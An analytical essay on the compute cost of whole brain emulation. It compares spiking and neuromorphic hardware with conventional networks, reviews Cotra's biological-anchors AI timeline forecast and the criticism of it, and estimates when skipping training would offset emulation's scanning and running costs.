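Engineers also build spiking networks for tasks such as classifying images, rather than to copy a brain. These can be compared more directly with ordinary networks because both can do the same task. Spiking networks should have an advantage because a spike is either present or absent, so the chip can add a weight instead of multiplying it. Many papers count only the saving from replacing multiplication with addition.

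Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) included the energy needed to move data when they compared spiking and non-spiking networks in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*. They paired each spiking network with a non-spiking one that had the same structure and weight precision. A spiking neuron that runs for T time steps can fire from 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 possible outputs. The matching neuron in the non-spiking network sends one whole number with just enough bits to express the same range. For 15 time steps, that is a 4-bit number.

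They measured how often the neurons fired and put the rates into an energy model based on specialised chips. A ratio above 1 means the spiking network used more energy.

| Task | Time steps | Spiking energy ÷ ordinary energy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting small photographs into 10 categories | 3 to 8 | 0.99 to 2.24 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 categories | 3 to 8 | 1.26 to 2.27 |
| Seven language-understanding tests | 3 | 1.5 |
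| Llama-2 7B, a language model | 15 | 3.8 |

The accuracies within each pair were close. The language model had the worst result because its neurons fired so often that sending every time slot, including the empty ones, took less energy than sending each spike separately. Fifteen one-bit slots contain 3.75 times as many bits as one 4-bit number, which almost exactly matches the result.

With five time steps, a spiking network broke even only if fewer than 5.7% of its slots contained a spike, which is about 0.29 spikes per connection for each answer. A brain that recognises ten images a second at an average rate of 1 Hz would send 0.1 spikes per connection per image, well below that threshold. Real neurons may fire fewer spikes per image than artificial ones do. But a brain model would also have to update each neuron over far more time steps.

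*STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking versions of the transformer (the type of network behind most language models), found that a spiking model and an ordinary network with low-precision numbers used nearly the same amount of energy. The spiking model used less for arithmetic, 11.57 millijoules against 16.34. But it used more for memory, because it had to keep updating the voltage of every neuron, so its total was slightly higher, at 17.16 millijoules against 16.51. The spiking model would have looked 2.5 times more efficient if it had been compared with an ordinary network with 32-bit numbers, which used 43.16 millijoules.

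The choice of baseline may also explain the most favorable result for spiking networks. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) reports that a spiking-style language model used up to 78.5% less energy, including data movement, than one compressed with GPTQ. GPTQ compresses a model's weights but leaves the signals between its layers at higher precision, so it is a weaker baseline than the matched networks Yan and colleagues used.

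All of these estimates are calculated from energy models rather than measured. They range from about a fifth of the ordinary network's energy to about four times that energy. This range is small compared with the factors of 40 or 2,000 above, so spikes themselves don't seem to be what makes brain simulation demanding.

### Hardware built for spikes

An advocate of emulation can reply that the penalty comes from the chip. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone similarly told Carlsmith that a brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a standard computer keeps the two apart and incurs overhead moving data between them. Neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by nervous systems, put memory beside the processors and compute only when a spike arrives.

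Yan and colleagues tested how much this could change. For their main results, they assumed, partly from measurements of Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi, that moving one bit as part of a spike takes twelve times as much energy as moving it in a dense stream. They then varied that ratio for the twelve image-sorting networks.

| Energy per bit moved, spike ÷ dense | Spiking energy ÷ ordinary energy | Spiking network used less |
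|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 to 0.87 | 12 of 12 |
| 4 | 0.54 to 1.02 | 11 of 12 |
| 12 | 0.99 to 2.27 | 1 of 12 |
| 64 | 1.32 to 2.28 | 0 of 12 |

Better routing of spikes would be enough to reverse the result. Software could also improve. Landsmeer and colleagues note that developers of machine-learning libraries have put most of their effort into vector and matrix operations, because AI programs use them.

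Brain simulations have also become more efficient. For the patch of cortex that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated, the best published results are 601 nanojoules per synaptic event on SpiNNaker (an early neuromorphic machine), 74 on a recent graphics chip and 13 on the IPUs. Some of these figures cover a whole circuit board and others only the chip, so small differences mean little. Much of the progress probably comes from newer chips, since Schöfmann and colleagues report that speed gains on ordinary processors, graphics chips and SpiNNaker have largely followed hardware improvements. They credit their own record partly to the fast memory beside each of the IPU's processors.

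The main weakness of purpose-built chips is memory capacity. Fast on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, and 300 million synapses filled four IPUs. At that density, the human brain would need about 2.3 million IPUs, compared with 20,000 to 40,000 H100s. BrainScaleS-2, a chip that imitates neurons with analogue circuits, holds 131,072 synapses, so a human brain would need more than a billion of these chips. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system with 128 billion synapses, comes closest, but matching the brain would still take about 1,300 systems. Purpose-built hardware also restricts what a model can contain. Loihi limits the precision of weights and the behaviour of neurons, and SpiNNaker at first had to run 20 times slower than real time to simulate the cortical patch in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Such hardware could probably remove much of the energy penalty, but nobody has yet combined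 that efficiency with enough memory for a human brain.

### Which way the gap errs

On present hardware, a ratio of FLOP/s most likely understates how much more hardware an emulation would need. The 40-to-70-fold correction assumes that the functional estimate describes dense arithmetic, which isn't quite true. The figure of 10^15 comes mostly from counting spikes, so its operations are scattered rather than dense. A dense network can't skip silent connections. With one weight for each of the brain's synapses, all used ten times a second, it would need 3.4×10^15 FLOP/s, or between three and four H100s. At a hundred times a second, it would need 34 H100s. Even then, the emulation would take at least 700 times as many chips, slightly more than the original ratio of 600.

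Memory is the more serious objection. At two bytes per weight, 1.7×10^14 weights would fill about 4,300 H100s, and the emulation's disadvantage would shrink to a factor of 6 to 10. AI companies need much less memory per user because they serve many users from one copy of the weights, which also keeps the matrix units busy. Copies of an emulated brain can't share weights for long, because each copy's synapses change with its own experience. But the same would be true of copies of an AI system that each learned continually from their own experience. If such a system also needed as many weights as a brain has synapses, the ratio of FLOP/s would greatly overstate the difference in cost.

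## Emulation cost as an upper bound in AI timeline forecasts

Forecasters have mostly used the lower of the two brain-compute figures. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy that builds on Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI with 2020 algorithms and when a developer could afford it.

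Cotra's calculation doesn't use emulation, but emulation supports a simple argument for an upper bound on the compute that human-level AI could need. This bound covers only the compute needed to run a finished program, while most of the compute in her forecast goes into finding such a program.

### From brain compute to a date

The model has four steps:

1. Cotra starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, to allow for 2020 neural networks being somewhat less efficient than brains. A transformative model would then perform about 10^16 FLOP for each second of work at human speed.
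2. She estimates the number of parameters from existing networks, which use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass. At 0.1 to 10 passes a second, her central figure is 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.
3. Larger models need more training data, so model size largely determines training compute.
4. Trends in prices, spending and algorithms determine the year when a developer can afford that much compute.

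The third step uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs, where α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds the model has to run to get one data point's worth of feedback. A language model gets feedback on every word, while a model learning to run a company might get feedback on whether a decision was good only after months.

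Cotra applied the formula to a hypothetical model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed 3×10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP/s (between a bee's brain and a mouse's) and a horizon of one hour. The formula gave 2×10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. That cost would explain why nobody had built such a model.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. People learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Cotra guessed that developers would have to train a model to learn efficiently, as evolution did with animals. Feedback in evolution comes about once a generation, which suggests a long horizon. But the horizon could be shorter, because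 human trainers can reward a good step immediately and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

In the last step of the model, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years.

### The anchors and their weights

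Cotra made six estimates of training compute, each anchored to a different biological quantity, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized compute, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
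| Medium-horizon network | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 9 hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Brain-sized model, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, mainly because neural networks need much more data than children do. She then raised it again because 10^24 FLOP was not much more than developers had already used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train. She reasoned that if ten or a hundred times more compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it.

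For evolution, she used the nematode worm as a stand-in for the average animal:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The upper bound in Cotra's model is the compute used by evolution. She gave a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and assumed that otherwise it would not arrive this century. Whole brain emulation is not one of her anchors. Where she sets them out, she mentions it only as a technology that a transformative model might help to invent.

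*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance by 2036, while her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive settings gave 45%.

### The upper-bound argument

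Emulation gives a ceiling of a different kind:

- Premise 1: a computer running at E FLOP/s can emulate a capable person's brain in real time.
- Premise 2: the emulation can do any mental work that the person can, so it is human-level AI.
- Conclusion: at least one human-level AI program needs no more than E FLOP/s to run.

The event-driven count for a detailed brain model gives an E of about 5×10^17. The true minimum could be far lower, since the argument shows only that one program of this size would work.

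Premise 1 is weaker because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. If it needed thousands of compartments per neuron, E would rise to 10^21 or more. The argument would still be valid, but a limit that high would rule out very little. Premise 2 requires an emulation that can learn, so the model has to include long-term plasticity.

The bound makes little difference in Cotra's model because her central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s is already well below E. She allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side, so her range extends to roughly 10^19, and the bound implies that no one needs a model at the top of that range. Developers might still build one, because a large model can be easier to train than the smallest one that would work.

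The bound doesn't apply to the compute needed to find the program. People building an emulation would get their program by measuring a brain. Evolution and a person's upbringing have already produced its wiring and synaptic weights, so the builders don't need compute to find them. A machine-learning developer has to search for parameter values that work, and can't tell how long the search will take just from knowing that such values exist.

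The argument limits F in the formula but does not change H, K or α. In the medium-horizon anchor, training a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s takes 3×10^34 FLOP, which is enough to run the finished model for about 100 billion years.

A bound on the search has to come from a search that succeeded, which is why evolution is the natural ceiling for training compute. Even so, 10^41 isn't a strict upper bound. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode allows roughly one operation per second for each of its 7,500 or so synapses. Anyone who wanted to be sure of repeating evolution's success would have to copy the animals' nervous systems in as much detail as an emulation does. With the operation counts from the 2025 emulation report, a worm with 300 neurons takes:

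300 × 345 × 10^4 + 7,500 × 8 × 10^4 = 1.6×10^9 FLOP/s

That is 160,000 times Cotra's figure, and it would raise the evolution anchor to about 10^46 before counting bodies or surroundings. Cotra knew that her total left things out, such as the chemistry of early animals with very few neurons. She also thought engineers could improve on evolution, which used huge populations and very noisy feedback, and she treated the two considerations as roughly offsetting.

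### The effect of a thousandfold error

Suppose that a transformative model had to match a low emulation estimate, so that Cotra should have started from 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^15. In her neural network anchors, the number of parameters rises in proportion to FLOP/s. The model would take 1,000 times as much compute to run and would need about 250 times as much data:

1,000 × 1,000^0.8 = 10^5.4, or about 250,000

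Cotra gives a rounder version of the same rule, in which one order of magnitude in model size adds about two in training compute.

But an emulation's extra operations come mostly from more frequent updates and more detailed neurons, not from extra parameters. If a machine-learning model needed more compute for similar reasons, only F would rise, and training compute would rise 1,000-fold. The genome and lifetime anchors also rise 1,000-fold, as does the evolution anchor if the same correction applies to every animal.

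The resulting delay depends on how fast effective compute grows. The fastest rate in the table was measured, and the other two are competing accounts of what forecasters had expected.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from three orders of magnitude | Delay from 5.4 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | 13.6 years |
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 years | 9.7 years |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |

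These delays assume that growth continues at the same rate. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of a later forecasting model, projects that physical compute will keep growing at its current rate only until about 2030. After that, a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation. Three extra orders of magnitude would take much longer then than now.

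### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that the resources one process uses are weak evidence of what a very different process will use. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the extrapolated trends irrelevant.

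In the comments on his post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that extra compute can always make up for an older algorithm, and asked whether chatbots in the style of the 1960s program ELIZA could rival GPT-3 at any scale. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, described a comparison of chess programs in which modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the actual winner's compute. But 1995 software basically couldn't reach 2015 performance with any amount of compute. Effective compute treats a better algorithm as if it were a larger computer, and the chess result suggests that this works only when the algorithmic improvement is small.

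Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the neural network anchors, which assume that a trained model will need roughly as much compute as a brain. It is much weaker against the emulation argument. An emulation reproduces the brain's own processes, so those processes are the right basis for estimating its compute.

In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's model as a way to set bounds on AI timelines. He agrees that it has most of the specific weaknesses critics have pointed out but still finds the method very useful. Reading the evolution anchor as a bound is reasonable, and Kosoy suggested a similar justification. If human researchers can find algorithms at least as good as biology's, they will match biology by the time they have as much compute, and perhaps sooner.

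This defence supports the anchors only as upper bounds. Nothing in biology rules out human-level AI that takes less compute than a brain or a childhood, so the anchors do little to constrain the earliest possible date. The limits, 10^24 and 10^41, are also 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 43 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth. Another commenter complained that most people who use the model just look at its median.

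### The forecast in hindsight

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks she was right about the importance of scale and nearly right about spending and prices. He attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI measured the gain at 200% a year, a tripling. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold.

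Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than a broad ability. Alexander points out that later research found faster progress on harder tasks. But halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain each year, so using the study's figure unchanged would have removed only about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale.

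Some of Alexander's figures don't match Cotra's report. He counts five anchors instead of six and gives evolution 10^45 FLOP instead of 10^41, but neither error affects his argument. The discrepancy in growth rates matters more. He uses 3.6 both for the measured growth in physical compute and for the growth in effective compute expected by Cotra and Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 successor to her model. *Takeoff speeds update*, apparently the analysis he draws on, puts Davidson's expected growth at about 2.5-fold and the actual growth at about 12-fold. Cotra's own settings for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.4-fold growth.

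A rough calculation supports the lower rate. The table gives the year when effective compute would reach each median if it grew at a constant rate from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Yearly growth | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon | Medium horizon, raised by 10^5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2040 | 2049 | 2058 | 2062 |
| 3.6-fold | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 | 2050 |
| 10.7-fold | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | 2036 |

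The medium-horizon anchor is near the middle of Cotra's combined estimate, so its date should be close to her median of 2052. Growth of 2.5-fold gives a date within three years of 2052, while 3.6-fold gives one 11 years too early. If 2.5-fold is right, slow algorithmic progress explains only about half of the error in growth, and physical compute explains the rest.

The bottom row also shows that the brain estimate mattered little by comparison. Even with a brain estimate a thousand times larger and correspondingly more parameters, growth at the measured rate reaches the medium-horizon anchor 16 years before Cotra's median.

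Alexander also argues that current AI has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models already complete tasks that take people hours. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". The task lengths he cites, from the AI-testing organisation METR, describe what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model must run during training to get one data point. If models trained mostly on short-horizon feedback can do hours of work, that is evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

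Correcting the growth rates may not be enough to fix the forecast either. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But in *Takeoff speeds update*, those numbers only move full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a lower compute requirement. The update assumes that AI systems from late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and extrapolates from there instead of from the brain. This cuts the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32. The 2.5% is a guess, but the reduction of nearly four orders of magnitude suggests that the original requirement may also have been much too high.

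In a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, a critic defends Yudkowsky and credits much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while working on an answer. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic treats the shift to test-time compute as the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander had already called it an interesting kink, too small to count as a new paradigm. Cotra's model has no term for test-time compute, so on this point the critic is right that the model missed something important.

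The reply also objects to averaging the anchors, since an average is only useful if each estimate makes sense. It criticizes the evolution anchor in particular for being more than 90% nematodes. That percentage isn't in Cotra's report, which uses the nematode as a typical ancestor. The report estimates about 10^25 FLOP/s for nematodes and 7×10^24 for the people alive today. The wider objection is fair, but dropping the evolution anchor would hardly change the median. The reply's claim that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better is harder to check because he gave few numbers. According to Alexander's 2022 essay, the clearest was an even-odds bet on 2030 that Yudkowsky didn't mean entirely seriously.

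### Brain compute in later models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, no longer uses brain compute as an input to its timelines model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks now provide better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and judge what length would amount to automating all of an AI company's coding. They then adjust for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up its own development. Effective compute is still central to the model.

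This replaces one uncertain conversion with another, since somebody still has to guess which task length is long enough. However, each new AI system provides a data point, while a brain estimate can stay the same for years. The forecasts still depend heavily on the rest of the model. The December 2025 version put the median for a superhuman coder at 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the previous version, mostly because of changes in how it modeled the automation of AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, with an allowance for slower growth in compute and staff, would lead to a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Neither forecast relied on new information about the brain.

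*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless credits brain-based forecasts with a surprisingly good record. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Moravec's record depends on which prediction is counted. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in 1988 he expected human-level AI by 2010. In a passage that Christiano quotes, he predicts only that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

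Brain compute is still useful for judging how much more efficient AI software could become. Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, have modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without extra hardware. Their model relies mainly on past trends in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. How long such trends can last depends on how far current methods are from the limit of efficiency, and human learning offers one point of comparison.

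At 10^15 FLOP/s, a person reaches full working ability in about 10^24 FLOP. If an AI system needed 10^28 FLOP of training to reach the same level, the comparison would suggest that training could become at least 10,000 times more efficient. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the same upbringing takes 10^27 FLOP, and the suggested improvement falls to at least tenfold. The larger figure is safer to rely on because an emulation of a growing brain would learn what the child learned, but it includes the compute for simulating neurons, which a learning program may not need. Learning might take less compute than either figure, since brains may be far from the most efficient learners possible. However, a newly initialised neural network lacks what evolution has built into a child's brain.

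## Emulation without training compared with training plus running a model

An emulation would need hundreds of times as many FLOP/s as the functional estimate, but it could still use less compute overall because it might not need training. Developers have to use a great deal of compute to train a machine-learning model before it can do useful work. A working adult's brain has already been trained by decades of childhood, school and practice, and if a scan captured the results, the emulation could start work immediately.

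### Porting software without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a different kind of computer. A programmer who understands a program's language can port the program without understanding how it works. In a brain, the equivalent of the language is how small parts such as synapses and cells respond to signals.

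In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the journalist John Horgan that porting a brain would take three technologies: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.

In 1994, Hanson saw the alternative to emulation as programmers designing an intelligent system from scratch. Emulation had a great advantage over that approach because nobody had to understand the brain as a whole. Machine learning now has much the same advantage, because training finds the weights and developers don't need to know how those weights produce intelligent behaviour. Emulation's main remaining advantage is that it skips the training.

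Hanson pointed out that nobody has to raise a copied emulation to adulthood or teach it a profession. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about a society of emulations, adds that an employer could train one emulation to do a job and copy it a million times. The first scans would be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones of young people who are better at learning. But a trained model's weights are just as easy to copy, so copying doesn't favour emulation over machine learning. The book also assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which now looks very unlikely.

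Sandberg and Bostrom add that an emulator's builders still have to understand the brain well enough to recognise which data matter, and know enough about its higher-level activity to test whether the emulation works.

Under their success criteria, a "species generic" emulation has the full human range of behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. Only an individual emulation would be "already educated" from the start, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic.

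### The break-even time

A simple formula shows when skipping training is worth the extra running compute. Let T be the FLOP needed to train a model and I the FLOP/s needed to run it. Let S be the fixed cost of scanning and modelling a brain, converted into FLOP, and E the FLOP/s needed to run the emulation. Let t be the total running time in seconds, summed over all copies.

Machine learning: T + I × t

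Emulation: S + E × t

The two totals are equal at the break-even time:

t = (T − S) / (E − I)

If E is larger than I and T is larger than S, emulation takes less compute before this point and machine learning takes less after it. The comparison assumes that the model and the emulation do equally good work at the same speed.

Take T = 10^27 FLOP, a round figure for a very large training run, with I = 10^15 FLOP/s and E = 10^18 FLOP/s. Suppose for now that scanning and modelling are free, so S = 0. Then:

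10^27 / (10^18 − 10^15) ≈ 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years

One emulation could run continuously for 32 years before it used more compute than the trained model. A thousand copies running at once would together reach that point in under 12 days.

| Emulation's running rate, E (FLOP/s) | Break-even, total running time | With 1,000 copies | With a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Never: emulation always takes less | Never | Never |
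| 5×10^17 | 63 years | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| 10^18 | 32 years | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^22 | 28 hours | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

At 10^15, the emulation takes the same compute to run as the model, so it always uses less in total because it skips training. Hanson's 1994 essay used this figure, in instructions per second, to illustrate how small an emulation's hardware could be. But no estimate in the 2008 or 2025 reports is that low for a human brain simulated with individual neurons. At 10^18, emulation uses less total compute only for small amounts of work, such as a few experts running for a few years. At 10^22, it uses less only if the running time of all copies adds up to less than about a day. Hanson's army of a million workers would pass the break-even point within its first hour at any of the three higher rates.

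The model's running rate, I, has little effect on the break-even time. Raising I a hundredfold, to 10^17 FLOP/s, would move break-even at E = 10^18 only from 32 years to 35. The break-even time depends mainly on the ratio of T to E, which is the number of seconds of emulation that the training compute could run.

The result is therefore very sensitive to T. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor for training compute was 3×10^34 FLOP. At that level, an emulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s would break even after 950 million years, and a million copies running at once would break even after 950 years. Anyone who believed that anchor in 2020 had a good reason to expect emulation to take less compute than training and running a model.

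T could also be infinite, if no amount of training produced a model as capable as a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes emulation as a route to human-level AI that doesn't depend on advances in machine learning and has different bottlenecks. This is a better reason to keep working on emulation than any saving in compute. But emulation still depends partly on machine learning, because the software that traces neurons through brain scans uses it.

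Emulation compares less favourably with training in dollars than in FLOP. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder uses a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100. If training runs at 40% of the chip's rated speed for dense 16-bit arithmetic, a dollar buys about 7×10^17 FLOP, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.4 billion. An emulation that occupies 20,000 to 40,000 H100s, mostly for their memory, costs $40,000 to $80,000 an hour, so the training budget would pay for two to four years of emulation. Dividing the training run's FLOP by the roughly 6×10^17 FLOP/s that the same emulation needs gives 53 years.

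Distilling the emulation into a smaller network could reduce E, but the compute for distillation would then count towards S.

### What scanning and modelling would cost

In reality S is far from zero. djbinder divides the work into two parts, both of which an emulation needs. Scanning means reading out the state of one particular brain, including which neurons connect and how strongly, which is like obtaining the weights of a trained network. "Functionalization" means finding the rules by which neurons compute and change.

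Most of this money would be spent on microscopes, chemicals and laboratory work rather than computing. The table converts it into FLOP at the same price as before so it can be used in the formula. The dollar figures are all rough. The one for the mouse emulation comes from Schons, and the others come from djbinder.

| Item | Cost | FLOP the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with expansion microscopes | $4 billion | 3×10^27 |
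| Scan with electron microscopes instead | About $100 billion | 7×10^28 |
| Image storage for a year | $0.1 billion to $2.4 billion | 7×10^25 to 2×10^27 |
| 10^6 to 10^8 measurements of how neurons change | $0.1 billion to $10 billion | 7×10^25 to 7×10^27 |
| A mouse emulation as a rehearsal | $1 billion | 7×10^26 |

Even with the lowest figure for each item, S is $5.2 billion, or about 4×10^27 FLOP. This is nearly four times the T in the example, so T − S is negative and emulation is always more expensive, however little it is used. If T were 10^28 FLOP, emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s would be less expensive until total running time reached about 190 years, which a thousand copies would reach in 69 days.

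The low scanning figure depends on equipment that nobody has yet built. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. At the speed of the best existing method for tracing dense tissue, one microscope would take 900,000 years to scan a human brain. djbinder assumes that engineers can combine this method with optics that are 56 times faster but don't yet have the necessary resolution. This would cut the work to 16,000 microscope-years, so 16,000 microscopes could finish it in a year.

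The storage figures may also be too low. They are based on about one zettabyte (10^21 bytes) of images, compressed a hundredfold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect 2 to 2.8 zettabytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres, which would at least double the storage cost.

The table also leaves out proofreading, in which people correct software's mistakes in tracing neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. This is an overestimate, since most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, but software would still have to do nearly all the correcting. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, or a year's work for about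 two million people.

Schons estimates that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, but it could cost ten times more and take 20 to 50 years longer. The estimate also depends on success with a much smaller brain first. Schons expects the first human wiring diagram alone to cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the lower figure for a complete emulation depends on those prices falling. At $30 billion, S would be 2×10^28 FLOP, and machine learning would cost less at any T below that.

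Failed attempts would raise the cost. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later discover that they missed an important molecule, they can't scan the same brain again. According to Schons, researchers made hundreds of attempts before they recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. If each human scan had a one-in-four chance of success, the project would need four scans on average, or $16 billion at $4 billion each. Later scans should cost less, though, because the project would already have the microscopes.

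T needs similar additions, because developers also use compute for experiments, abandoned models and training data. If these doubled the training compute, T would be 2×10^27 FLOP, still only about half the lowest estimate of S. S may be lower for later emulations. djbinder thinks people differ mostly in their wiring rather than in the rules by which neurons change, so researchers might need to discover the rules only once.

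The formula works if S is converted into FLOP, but extra compute can't replace the laboratory work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. A developer with spare chips can start a larger training run immediately, but an emulation project would still have to wait for its data.

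### Why an emulation needs to keep learning

The rules for how neurons change are the most uncertain part of S. The rules for changes over a few seconds are fairly well understood, but lasting changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours, and new connections form over days to weeks. To observe these slower changes, researchers would have to track individual synapses in a living brain, but the methods that can image synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue.

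One alternative is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them and examine their molecules. Each measurement costs perhaps $30 to $100 and shows a neuron's state at only one moment. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed, so the table covers a hundredfold range.

Researchers could also simulate the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule. A simulation records every step, so it might replace 10 to 100 physical measurements. But djbinder estimates that each simulation would take 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, so all of the training compute in the example would cover only 1,000 to 100,000 simulations. Better algorithms could make simulation much more efficient, but researchers running physical experiments will always have to wait one to three months for the neurons to mature.

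A project could avoid this work by building a frozen emulation, which lacks long-term plasticity. djbinder expects such an emulation to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

That is too short even for some of the briefest jobs in *The Age of Em*. Hanson imagines most work going to "spurs", copies that finish a task within a working day and then end or retire. Many of these tasks take about an hour, and a spur has to remember at the end of the hour what it read at the beginning. A frozen emulation could keep written notes, as people with severe amnesia do, but it would be a poor substitute for an experienced professional.

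Approximate rules might not be good enough either. Antidepressants, sleep loss and even a small genetic difference in one enzyme can affect how people think, feel or learn. djbinder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would probably be recognisable as the same person but would drift, like someone taking a drug for a long time. Hanson expected that models that got details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong would probably go mad.

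Teaching an emulation that can learn also takes compute. At 10^18 FLOP/s, five years of professional training takes 1.6×10^26 FLOP. This would be needed only once per profession, since the trained emulation could then be copied. But training for six professions would use nearly as much compute as the whole training run in the example, and a single training run can teach a model many subjects.

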